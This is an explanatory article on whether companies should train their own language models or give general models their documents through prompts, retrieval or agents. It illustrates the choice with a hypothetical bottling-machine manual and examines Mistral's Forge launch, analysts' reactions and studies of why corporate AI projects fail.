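# The debate over whether companies need their own custom-trained language models

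## How a language model can be given a company's knowledge

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and produce code. A company that wants one to answer questions about its own business can give a general model, meaning one sold for all uses and not trained on any one customer's data, the relevant documents when a question arrives. Or it can train a model on those documents, so that their content becomes part of the model. The French AI company Mistral argued for training when it launched Forge, a platform for building custom models, in March 2026. TechCrunch's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI* (2026) reported its reasoning that most company AI projects fail because the models learned from the internet instead of decades of internal documents, and so do not understand the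 business. The opposing view is that a strong general model given the right documents needs little or no extra training. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, granted in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* (2026) that existing models "can get you very far", but said a firm needs a custom one when it wants an edge over competitors who can buy the same models.

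### What a general model has learned

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that determine its output. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, programming languages, a good deal of reasoning and many facts. The strongest general models are called frontier models.

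A language model's training data mostly excludes companies' internal files. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Opus 5 as more than 10 trillion tokens of text from web crawls, code repositories, licensed collections, AI-written text and other sources. Anthropic's crawler does not bypass paywalls or password protection, and the company trains on users' conversations if they send feedback or otherwise allow it. The crawler does cover document-sharing sites, so the training data may well include the manual of a common washing machine, but it should not include a service manual behind a dealer login.

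A model can sometimes work out facts it has never read, because much of the world follows patterns. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. When they asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Their analysis implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More generally, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

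An internal part number is arbitrary, like a birthday, so a model can't infer it from other examples. A model has been trained on thousands of approval rules and can write a typical one, but it will get the company's spending limit wrong. An in-house programming language is a larger gap because the model lacks a whole system. Salamanca told VentureBeat that no off-the-shelf model had ever encountered the internal language used at Ericsson, the telecoms firm.

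### Facts, procedure and style

A service engineer for a hypothetical maker of bottling machines reports from a customer's plant that a machine has stopped with fault code F-2317, and asks what to do. Only the company's manual explains the code, which means that a filling valve closes too slowly. The remedy is to vent the air line, check the supply pressure, replace the valve seal and tighten the cover to 12 newton-metres. Some months later the company finds that covers crack at that setting and lowers it to 9 newton-metres. A general model without the manual can at best reply that it does not recognise the code. It may instead give a plausible but wrong meaning, such as a motor overload, and send the engineer to the wrong part of the machine.

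The fault code's meaning and the torque figure are facts. Procedure is knowing how to do the job, including which cause to rule out first, when a second fault code changes the diagnosis, and how to write a working script in the machine's control language. Style is the form of the answer, such as a safety warning at the top, short numbered steps, and the firm's own names for parts.

The line between facts and procedures is not sharp, since anyone can look up a written procedure. The hard cases are skills that no single page conveys. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes one at the software company C3 AI, whose proprietary Type System does not appear in public training data. Models could get the information through search and tools, but in Lorica's judgement they still had not really learned how the system worked.

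Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write a model's output as y = M(x; θ), where M is the model, x is the input and θ is the model's weights. Each way of supplying company knowledge changes x, changes θ, or adds a few new weights alongside θ.

### Changing the input: prompts, retrieval and agents

The simplest method is to paste the manual into the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires no data beyond the manual. The model takes the meaning of F-2317 and the torque from the manual's text. When the manual changes, someone replaces the file, and the next answer gives the updated torque of 9 newton-metres. The prompt can also include instructions about style. However, this method only suits small collections. In 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual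 Retrieval* recommended it for collections below 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. At that rate, a manufacturer with 300 manuals of 300 pages each has about 36 million tokens.

Larger collections need retrieval-augmented generation (called retrieval or RAG for short). In the survey's notation, this is y = M(x, R(x, K); θ), where a search function R picks passages from the document collection K and adds them to the question, and θ again stays fixed. Anthropic describes the usual steps. Software cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens. A separate embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists. The system converts each incoming question the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers and puts them into the prompt.

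Search by meaning can work poorly for fault codes. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may return passages about error codes in general and miss the one with that exact string. Keyword search, an older method, finds it, so good systems run both searches and merge the results. Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a passage from its context. A chunk that reads "tighten the cover to 12 newton-metres" is of little use if the machine's name appears two pages earlier. Anthropic had a model write a line of context for each chunk before indexing it. Together with keyword search, this cut the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 2.9%.

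To update the database, the bottling firm has to index the revised pages and delete the old ones. If both versions remain, the search may return either.

At the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, operators of one naval system have over 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about faults to retrieval systems built on small models that ran locally, so that no document left the premises. When a question used the manual's own terms and named the right document, the best model gave a wrong answer 8% of the time. This rose to 36% when one of those was missing and 56% when both were. Much of the problem was in the search. Replacing technical terms with everyday synonyms cut the chance of finding the right passage among the first four results from 41% to 19%. The researchers concluded that the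 system must always show its sources, so that operators can check an answer before acting on it.

In a test without the manuals, 40% of answers to the best-worded questions were still at least partly right, presumably because advice such as checking a cable and then replacing a sensor applies to many machines. Such general advice doesn't help with F-2317.

These systems searched once and then answered. An agent is a model that works through several steps and uses tools such as search, code or company databases. Given the engineer's question, it might search for F-2317, find that the page refers to a bulletin for newer machines, look up the serial number in the firm's records and then open the bulletin. If the first search fails, it can try other words, which addresses part of the Fincantieri problem. An agent still changes only the model's input, and each extra step lengthens that input and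 delays the answer. The agent needs access to the systems and permission to use them more than it needs data, and it can use a revised manual once the source is updated.

### Changing behaviour: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers put a model through post-training, a set of stages that shape how it behaves. To add its own stage, a company needs either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further, or a vendor's training service. Training on the company's data changes the model's weights, and the result is a custom-trained model.

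Fine-tuning is post-training on examples of the wanted answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Song and colleagues list financial models fine-tuned on 10,000 to 136,000 examples. The bottling firm might collect several thousand past service questions and have senior engineers write model answers. The tuned model's answers then start with the warning, use the right part names and include a request for the serial number, even for codes outside the examples. Models learn style and some procedural habits well through fine-tuning.

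Training teaches facts less reliably. If F-2317 appears in the examples, the model may recall it, but it can't recall a code that appears in none of them. Revisions are harder still, because there is no page to replace. The firm has to write new examples with the new torque, train again and hope that the model forgets the old figure and nothing else. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers used LoRA to train a small open-weight model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the twentieth, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier nineteen if the training had only repeated each statement, and 36.8% if it had used varied examples. Larger models may do better, but a firm that issues amendments every month would still run a considerable risk of the model forgetting older ones.

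Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The firm would need a supply of realistic faults and a reliable way to score the diagnosis, perhaps a simulator of the machine. The method suits teaching procedure, since over many attempts the model could learn to ask for the pressure reading early and to open the manual before recommending a repair. Salamanca argues that companies relying on agents still need this sort of training to get the performance they want.

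Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that this kind of training can strengthen only what the model already gets right some of the time, and that a score carries very little information, however long the attempt. A model that has never seen the meaning of F-2317 would have to guess it by chance before training could reward it. How easily the model can be updated depends largely on what it has learned to do. If it learned to consult the manual, the new torque figure requires no training. If the firm changes the order of diagnosis, it has to change the grader and train the model again.

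### Continued pre-training and forgetting

A company can put the manuals themselves into the weights through continued pre-training, which resumes an existing model's training to predict the next token, this time on a large body of the company's text, such as manuals, bulletins, service reports and code. Done well, this lets the model answer the F-2317 question without a search, and perhaps connect F-2317 with a seal that three other machines share. Song and colleagues note that knowledge held in the weights adds no delay at inference, when the trained model is run to get answers. But the answer comes from no particular page, so the engineer has nothing to check it against.

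The quantity of text is a serious obstacle. *ShopX* (2026) describes a shopping model whose continued pre-training used about 70 billion tokens of shopping data. The bottling firm's 36 million tokens are about a two-thousandth of that. Repeating the same pages in training helps only for a while. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), gains stopped after about 20 exposures, and performance then fell sharply as the model overfitted to the exact wording. With paraphrases, gains continued to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights.

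*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) proposes rewriting the documents more thoroughly. A program picks out the entities in them (here the valve, the seal, the code) and prompts a language model to write new text about how they relate. Training on this text worked better than training on rephrased documents, which soon stopped improving accuracy. It achieved 80% of the accuracy gain that came from having the documents at hand when answering.

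Training a model on new material can also make it lose earlier abilities, a problem called forgetting. A model uses the same weights for every task, so an adjustment that improves its predictions about filling valves can worsen its performance on something unrelated. Researchers have studied forgetting in neural networks since at least 1989, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Thinking Machines measured it on an internal assistant. Training an 8-billion-weight model only on company documents raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%. Its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%, so an engineer who asked that model for a numbered list would often not get one.

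To keep a model from losing its old abilities, trainers usually mix general data with the company's data, a method called replay. When Thinking Machines made 30% of its mixture general chat, instruction following held at 79%, but the score on company questions dropped to 36%. No mixture fully preserved the original behaviour, and training with LoRA taught the model less and still caused forgetting. A further stage, in which the original model graded the retrained model's answers token by token, raised instruction following to 83% and the company score to 41%.

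The right amount of general data has to be found by experiment. *ShopX* used one general token for every two of shopping data, to protect instruction following, broad knowledge, other languages and basic reasoning. *DACP* (2025), which trained a model to summarise phone conversations, used equal shares of 25 billion tokens. Much less general data may still help. In experiments with short biographies, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that 10% replay (mixing in data from earlier training) preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay also improved learning of the new task, as if there had been 1.87 times as much task data for instruction following and 1.09 times as much for code.

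Changing a torque figure from 12 to 9 therefore takes a lot of work. The firm has to generate new text containing the new figure, mix in general data, run the training and test the whole model again, and the model may still occasionally give the old figure.

### Pre-training from scratch

The most demanding method is to train a model from scratch, starting with random weights. The model has to learn language as well as the fault codes, so the company needs a general corpus in addition to its own. The bottling firm's manuals would amount to fewer than four tokens for every million of the 10 trillion used to train a frontier model.

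A company that pre-trains its own model decides everything that goes into the training data. TechCrunch reports that this could help the model handle languages other than English and highly specialised data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* gives some support for including specialist text from the start, since it found that replay during continued pre-training did not make up for leaving that text out of the original pre-training. This strengthens the case for pre-training at firms with very large specialist collections, but few firms have them. According to Mistral AI's *Forge* product page, Forge offers methods ranging from pre-training to LoRA and reinforcement learning, and customers can start from Mistral's existing open-weight models. The companies Lorica studied also generally chose an open-weight model and built on it.

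Training from scratch would not solve the problem of the cracked covers either. No company would rebuild a model to change one torque figure, so the firm would still have to train the existing model further, and risk it forgetting other things, or let the model look the figure up.

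## Mistral Forge and the claim made for it

Mistral announced Forge on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the annual conference of the chipmaker Nvidia. Until then, Mistral had offered customers a simpler fine-tuning service. Forge covers the whole process, from preparing training data to running the finished model, and Mistral sells it to governments as well as companies.

### What Forge contains and who had it first

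Mistral's *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, the product page for Forge, divides the work into six stages. First, software generates extra training examples in the customer's own terminology, including rare cases that the firm's records barely cover. The model then trains on large amounts of the firm's text. The third stage adjusts its behaviour through fine-tuning, LoRA, reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. The fourth stage tests the model against measures the customer chooses. The firm can rerun these tests whenever the data or the model changes, to find out whether the model has lost something it had learned before staff notice. The fifth stage stores old versions so the firm can return to them, and the sixth runs the finished model.

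Free tools exist for much of this. Salamanca told VentureBeat that they come with "generic configurations", whereas Forge includes the training recipes Mistral worked out for its own flagship models, which cover matters such as how to mix different kinds of data. That could be worth paying for, since a firm would otherwise have to find the right mixture through expensive experiments. But a recipe for training a general model on a vast collection of text may not suit a firm that wants to train an existing model on 300 manuals.

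Mistral also places its own staff, called forward-deployed scientists or engineers, with customers. Salamanca told TechCrunch that companies usually lack the expertise to design good tests and to make sure they have the right amount of data.

Customers pay a licence fee for the platform and can pay extra for help with data and for the embedded scientists. Those who train on their own processors pay Mistral nothing for computing. Mistral publishes no prices for Forge and invites interested firms, on its product page, to talk to an expert. So nobody outside these contracts can work out whether a Forge model costs more or less than a retrieval system that does the same job.

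Training can run on Mistral's machines or in the customer's own data centre, where, Salamanca said, Mistral sees none of the data. Cloud-based rivals can't offer that, and it may matter more to a defence laboratory than a few points of accuracy. But privacy alone isn't a reason to train a model, since the Fincantieri researchers used retrieval and also kept every document on the premises.

The first users were ASML, Ericsson, the European Space Agency, the Italian consulting company Reply, and two Singaporean bodies: DSO National Laboratories, which does defence research, and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other public safety services. Some of them had other ties to Mistral. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, led Mistral's funding round in September 2025. Ericsson announced in February 2026 that it was acting as a design partner for Mistral's customisation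 platform. The list is good evidence that capable engineering organisations wanted to try Forge, but weaker evidence that an independent buyer compared it with retrieval and preferred it.

### Who said that most projects fail

TechCrunch's report opens with the claim that most company AI projects fail because the models don't understand the business. The reporter makes the claim in his or her own voice, without a figure, a study or a quotation from anyone at Mistral, though it is easy to mistake for Mistral's own argument. The next paragraph introduces Mistral as a company that sees an opportunity in the gap. On the site Techstrong.ai, *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* opens in much the same way, with a "graveyard" of projects that failed for lack of understanding. Mistral's staff may have made the point to both reporters in briefings, but neither opening names a source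 for it.

Mistral's announcement was milder. FCC Singapore's *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration* reproduces its main argument that most models learn from public data and aim at general use, while companies run on internal knowledge such as engineering standards, compliance policies and code. Forge is supposed to close that gap. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* lists the same points and adds that a model learns a firm's vocabulary and patterns of reasoning during training. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral Forge Transforms Proprietary Knowledge Into AI Models and Agents*, Mistral also predicted in the press release that building institutional knowledge into models would become more important as companies hand core operations to agents. None of these three accounts mentions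 failed projects.

The milder claim is plainly true, since general models do lack a firm's internal knowledge. But only a study of failed projects could support the stronger claim that most projects fail because of this lack. Even with that support, a firm would still have to choose a remedy, because retrieval, like custom training, supplies missing knowledge.

The phrase "from scratch" needs similar care. TechCrunch wrote that Mistral "says it is enabling companies to train models from scratch", and Techstrong.ai reported that companies were doing so on their proprietary data. But customers can start from Mistral's open-weight models, and most of the known projects do. Ericsson's began with Codestral, Mistral's model for writing code. The Indian IT firm Tata Consultancy Services became a Forge partner in May. *TCS partners with Mistral, becomes the first global systems integrator* (2026),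 a press release carried by South Africa Today, described the work as helping clients "design, fine-tune and deploy" AI systems, which is more modest than training models from scratch.

The word "pre-training" probably caused some of the confusion. Mistral uses it for training on large internal datasets, which could mean either continuing to pre-train an existing model or starting from random weights. HTX's work comes closest to the second. Mistral's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* describes Phoenix, a series of models that HTX is building alongside others that it only fine-tunes. Phoenix was pre-trained on material about Singapore and its public safety services, as well as text in ten languages spoken there. Mistral does not say there whether the models started from random weights. Either way, text in ten languages goes well beyond one agency's files, so even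 Phoenix is hardly built from proprietary data alone.

### Salamanca's argument

Salamanca gave VentureBeat the fullest case for Forge, and her argument doesn't depend on how many projects fail. She said fine-tuning services can get a company to a proof of concept, a trial that shows an idea can work, but not to the performance it was aiming for. AI scientists had moved on to more advanced tools, she said, and Forge would give customers the same ones.

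This is plausible, given how poorly fine-tuning teaches facts. But instead of heavier training, a firm disappointed with fine-tuning could put the manuals in a search index or switch to a stronger general model. Salamanca's comparison of Forge with a fine-tuning service leaves out both options.

She then argued that a custom model gives a firm an edge over competitors who can buy the same general models. Competitors can buy those models, but that doesn't mean a firm has to train its own. The bottling firm's advantage lies in its service records, which a rival can't buy, and a general model that searches them already gives the firm something no competitor has. Whether to train a model on the records instead depends on which method gives better answers.

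VentureBeat also asked why a company shouldn't simply connect the best frontier model to its systems through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that links models to outside tools and data using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Salamanca replied that some customers had problems "that no MCP server would ever solve", because the model itself needed the intelligence to solve them.

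Her case rests on this reply. A link to the company's systems can give a model any fact that somebody has written down, but not a skill that no document conveys. C3 AI's trouble with its Type System suggests that such cases exist, though Salamanca said only "some" and didn't estimate how many. A stronger general model may also get more out of the same reference manual, so a task that required training in March 2026 may not require it a year later.

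In its press release, Mistral extended the argument to agents, claiming that a custom model chooses tools more precisely, completes long tasks more reliably and makes decisions that reflect the company's own policies. A company could measure all three by giving the same hundred tasks to a custom model and to a general one with written instructions. VentureBeat's account of the release includes no such measurement.

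Salamanca's last argument was about control. She said some young technology companies had built products on closed models, and their systems crashed when a new release wrote longer answers than its predecessor. A firm that holds its own model's weights can decide when to change them. But an unmodified open-weight model offers the same protection, so this argument supports holding a model but doesn't by itself justify training one.

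Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technologist, gave TechCrunch a different reason. He said small models can't be as good as large ones on every topic, and customisation "lets us pick what we emphasize and what we drop". The bottling firm, for example, could trade a model's knowledge of poetry for better diagnosis. Small models are attractive because they are cheap to run. Mistral Small 4, which came out the day before Forge, has 119 billion weights but uses only 6 billion of them for any one query. Lacroix's argument, which has little to do with missing knowledge, succeeds if the customised small model does the firm's own tasks about as well as a large general one and the saving on each answer eventually covers the cost of training.

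### The three examples

Salamanca gave three examples of problems that general models couldn't handle. One came from a public institution whose ancient manuscripts had lost some text to damage. She said existing models failed because they had never been trained on such data, which had poor scans and some unique characters. Mistral built a model to fill in the missing text, and the institution's researchers now use it.

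Training looks like the right tool here. The missing words are not in any document, so a search cannot find them, and guessing missing text from the words around it is very close to what a model does in pre-training. But most companies have a very different problem, since their manuals are intact. The example also relies on Salamanca's account, because VentureBeat does not name the institution or report how often the model guesses correctly. The project may be the one with the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which Mistral lists as a customer for work on Ancient Greek.

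Ericsson is a better test, because many large companies have old code that few people understand. Salamanca said that moving the code out of the in-house language by hand took a year, and that each engineer first needed six months of preparation. Mistral adapted Codestral to translate the code, which she said made the process "more scalable and faster", though she didn't say how much faster. Ericsson's own announcement confirms that translating old code was one aim of the partnership. In a customer story of 21 May, Mistral (2026) still described it as initial work.

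The example compares the custom model with engineers working by hand. A more useful comparison for a firm deciding whether to train would be with a frontier model given the language's documentation, a few thousand lines of translated code and a compiler to check its attempts. General models had not been trained on the language, so a frontier model would start with no knowledge of it, but the example doesn't show how well it would do with those materials.

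The third customer was a hedge fund with its own language for quantitative trading, which it keeps on its own machines. Mistral helped the fund write custom benchmark tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train a model that outperformed on them. Salamanca said the result gave the fund the competitive edge it needed. This example is the hardest of the three to judge, because the report doesn't name the fund or quantify the improvement, and Mistral helped write the tests on which it then trained the model. A high score on those tests is expected, and it means little unless the model also does well on tasks it wasn't trained on. Still, the task suits reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether programs in a trading language run correctly and can grade thousands of attempts.

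### What the analysts made of it

Nick Patience, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, accepted part of Mistral's case. In *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* (2026), he wrote that companies had spent 18 months building retrieval systems and had found that invented answers level off without disappearing, that searching slows the system down, and that upkeep grows with the size of the collection. He thought Forge addressed these problems directly.

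He is right about speed, but he overstates the benefits of training on the other two points. A retrained model also produces made-up answers, and it is harder to update than a search index.

Patience nevertheless concluded that Forge serves a "real but narrow segment". He had in mind drug research, chip design, specialised legal analysis and defence work with classified data. He thought a general model with well-structured prompts or light fine-tuning was enough for customer service, the most popular use of generative AI in Futurum's survey of early 2026. He also doubted that most companies could supply clean enough data for training. In another Futurum survey, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data instead of using it. Disorderly data also harms retrieval, but a firm can correct a search index one document at a time.

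Patience's hardest question was whether the choice of underlying model might matter less if the useful thing is an agent that finds context, operates tools and can call any frontier model. In that case, a firm has to weigh the benefit of having its own model against the expense of maintaining it for years. He saw the reinforcement learning in Forge as Mistral's answer to this question, but thought it was too early to judge.

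The analysts in CIO's *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models* (2026) disagreed with each other. Tulika Sheel of the research firm Kadence International expected building a model from scratch to remain realistic only for a few large companies with strong AI staff, big budgets and unusual data. She considered fine-tuning and retrieval cheaper and more practical for most others. She made an exception for heavily regulated, multilingual or highly specialised work, where she thought a general model with retrieval might lack the nuance and consistency needed.

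Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research was more favourable. He said fully customised models can give more accurate and relevant answers than the retrieval that companies now use with frontier models, though CIO reports no test to support this. He also said customers want more sovereignty, meaning an organisation's or country's control over the technology it depends on, than a frontier model tuned for banking or healthcare gives them. Demand for sovereignty is growing in Europe and the Middle East, he said. His point about sovereignty could hold even if retrieval proved more accurate.

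Faisal Kawoosa, founder of the research firm Techarc, thought companies were still working out what they wanted from AI. He predicted experiments with Forge but no serious deployments for at least two years, or until March 2028 at the earliest. Mistral's page on custom training advertises more than 100 custom models in production. If these are serious deployments, Kawoosa was too pessimistic. But the page counts everything from fine-tuning to full pre-training as customisation, and doesn't say what the models do or how many were built with Forge.

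### What has appeared since the launch

In March 2026 Patience asked whether Mistral would, within two quarters, publish accuracy comparisons between Forge models and retrieval with OpenAI's or Google's models, or leave customers to run their own. That period ended in September. The Forge product page has no such comparison, and none of the posts listed on Mistral's blog between the launch and late August announces one in its title.

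Mistral has published customer news instead. Its *Customers* page states that DSO built a custom language model with Forge, so at least one of the first six users has produced a model. In May the company announced work with Airbus and BMW. For BMW, it is building models on engineering data for tasks such as crash simulation, though Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) doesn't mention Forge when describing this work. *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, from the French trade publication ActuIA, remarked that the most visible of these partnerships came with little financial detail. Patience's follow-up, *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (2026), still listed published outcomes among the things to watch for.

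Mistral says on its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, that ASML now identifies errors in sub-systems 70% faster. ASML was among the first Forge users, but Mistral doesn't attribute the gain to Forge there or say what ASML used before. A general model with access to ASML's fault records might have produced the same improvement.

Forge also has uses outside language. In December 2026 Mistral introduced Crash Dynamics, a model that predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal collision. It was trained on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles. After Mistral releases the weights in January 2027, carmakers will be able to use Forge to adapt the model to their own vehicles. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) offers the same option for models that forecast series of numbers, such as sensor readings. Retrieval cannot replace training in this kind of work, because no document records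 how an unbuilt car will crumple.

Mistral published a comparison in which adapting the crash model to a finer level of detail than it had trained on took one-eighteenth as much data as training a new model from scratch. The result supports Forge but weakens the case for companies training from scratch, since the whole saving came from starting with a model that somebody else had already trained. It does not show whether a firm should train a language model on its manuals or have the model look things up in them.

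Besides Forge, Mistral now sells nearly everything that the opposing view recommends. It released its general model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. The model has about a trillion weights, and Mistral calls it competitive with the strongest open models in the world. A platform called Studio links such a model to a company's data and systems through what Mistral calls "connectors and MCP servers". On its blog, Mistral also announced a Search Toolkit in May, for building search systems, and Agentic Search in August, which helps AI systems find, read and verify information in complex documents. These products don't contradict Salamanca, who claimed only that some problems are beyond such tools, but they suggest that Mistral expects a good deal of business from customers whose problems the tools can handle.

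Several of those customers are large, including the bank BNP Paribas, which runs Studio on its own infrastructure for some of its most sensitive processes, and the shipping company CMA CGM, which uses it for cargo release and transport orders. CMA CGM's head of AI, Julien Smadja, says that each new process is ready in weeks instead of months. In the same Mistral announcement, Gualtiero Bazzana of the engineering consultancy Alten complains that most industrial AI projects "still stall at the pilot stage". TechCrunch introduced Forge with nearly the same complaint, but Alten plans to get its clients' pilots into production by building agents and workflows in Studio.

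## What studies say about why company AI projects fail

TechCrunch's report opened with the claim that most company AI projects fail, and that they fail because the models don't understand the business. The usual evidence that most projects fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. They worked with NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2025), linked the figure to a sharp fall in technology shares that August.

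### Where the 95% comes from

Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They never show how they calculated the 95% figure. The most likely source is a chart about AI tools made for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. It shows that 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use.

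In April 2026 Rob Wiblin of the non-profit 80,000 Hours pointed out that 80 of those 100 organisations had never run a pilot, so they could not have had one fail. Of the 20 that had, 5 succeeded, or a quarter. If the chart draws only on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, then 5% is only two or three companies.

The definition of success was also demanding. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The paper's appendix gives a different test: use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach (2025) objected in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that a tool that saved a little time would fail the first test, but its return would not be zero. He also noted that the interview questions included one about measurable returns, but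 the researchers never published the answers.

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT did far better in the same chart. Of every 100 organisations, 50 had piloted one and 40 had put one into use. The comparison overstates their advantage, because the strict definition of success applied only to task-specific tools. Many of the task-specific tools presumably ran on the same general models, so differences in model knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

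Other surveys report widely varying failure rates. Kahn cites the consulting firm Capgemini, which found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global, which found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. In a Wharton survey from 2025, three-quarters of organisations reported positive returns, according to *MIT vs Wharton*, an article on Techstrong.ai. Many projects fail, but whether most do depends on what a survey counts as failure, and none of these percentages shows the cause.

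### The "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues asked about causes by having executives and staff rate how often they ran into common obstacles. Respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common, followed by worries about the quality of the model's output, poor design, weak support from executives and the difficulty of managing change.

The researchers blame what they call the learning gap, meaning that most tools don't remember feedback, adapt to their setting or improve with use. Kahn described the gap as a failure of people and organisations to learn how to use the tools, but the paper mostly attributes it to the tools themselves.

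This part of the paper helps Mistral most, because it seems to describe a market for Forge. Users complained that they had to supply too much context each time and couldn't fit the tools to their own workflows. Among executives, 66% wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63% systems that retain context. The most successful buyers demanded deep customisation to their own processes and data.

But a custom-trained model doesn't close the gap by itself. Its weights stay fixed between training runs, just as a general model's do. If a service engineer at the bottling firm corrects an answer on Monday, the model will probably repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless someone saves the correction and puts it into the prompt. A firm can do that just as easily with a general model.

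Challapally and colleagues recommend agents with lasting memory and name NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Wiblin calls this an undisclosed conflict of interest, since all four researchers work on AI agents. Kahn also notes the incentive but sees no sign that NANDA skewed its results.

The experience of one corporate lawyer interviewed for the study is a reason to doubt that the model is the main problem. Her firm spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it and it wrote better, even though the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. ChatGPT wasn't good enough for high-stakes contracts either, because it didn't retain clients' preferences or her earlier edits. A file of preferences given to the model before each draft would fix much of that without any training.

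### Bought tools and in-house builds

Another finding seems to hurt Mistral's case. Tools bought from or developed with an outside vendor reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. However, Challapally and colleagues admit that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind there were, and nobody can calculate a success rate without those totals. One of their tables labels nearly the same figures as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates. They also warn that firms that choose a vendor may differ in other ways from firms that build their own tools.

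Even if the gap is real, it is hard to say which side of it Forge falls on. A Forge customer builds its own model, but with Mistral's software and often with help from Mistral's scientists. The paper has a category for joint work between an internal team and a vendor, but gives no success rate for it because the data were insufficient. A tool "built in-house" also doesn't have to run on a model the company trained, and many of these tools probably used another company's model.

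Kahn's argument for buying applies more directly to Forge. He wrote that firms building their own systems rely on open-weight models, and that most of these still trailed the best closed models in 2025. He added that a 5% difference in reasoning ability or in how often a model makes up answers can matter a great deal in practice. A Forge customer who starts from one of Mistral's open-weight models starts with that disadvantage and has to overcome it through training.

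In a less noticed passage that should worry Mistral more, the NANDA paper reports that tools needing extensive customisation for one company often stalled at the pilot stage. The ones that struggled tended to involve complex internal logic or a firm's own rules of thumb, while tools for summarising calls, handling contracts and forms, and writing repetitive code did well. Salamanca could fairly cite this as evidence that general models can't handle a firm's hardest problems. A sceptic could reply that projects full of company-specific detail tend to fail whatever model they use. Challapally and colleagues don't report whether any of the tools used a custom-trained model, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

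The advice to buy is also dated. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Nearly a third said their company had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. But these companies are building software, which is much easier than building a model.

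### What other researchers blame

In 2024 the research institute RAND published a study of failed AI projects, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. The study is often cited for a failure rate of 80%, twice that of other technology projects. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, RAND took that figure from earlier research. If the comparison holds, around 40% of other technology projects fail, and a language model's lack of information about the business can't explain those failures.

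RAND's interviewees had at least five years' experience of building AI models, so much of what they described must have happened before ChatGPT. At that time, a company that wanted AI often had to train a model on its own data, for instance to forecast demand. Those projects still failed, because managers misunderstood or misdescribed the problem they wanted to solve, or because the company lacked the data to train a good model. ITPro reports that data scientists' lack of business knowledge was also a problem. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that RAND spoke mostly to engineers who weren't managers, so the study may overstate the failings of leaders.

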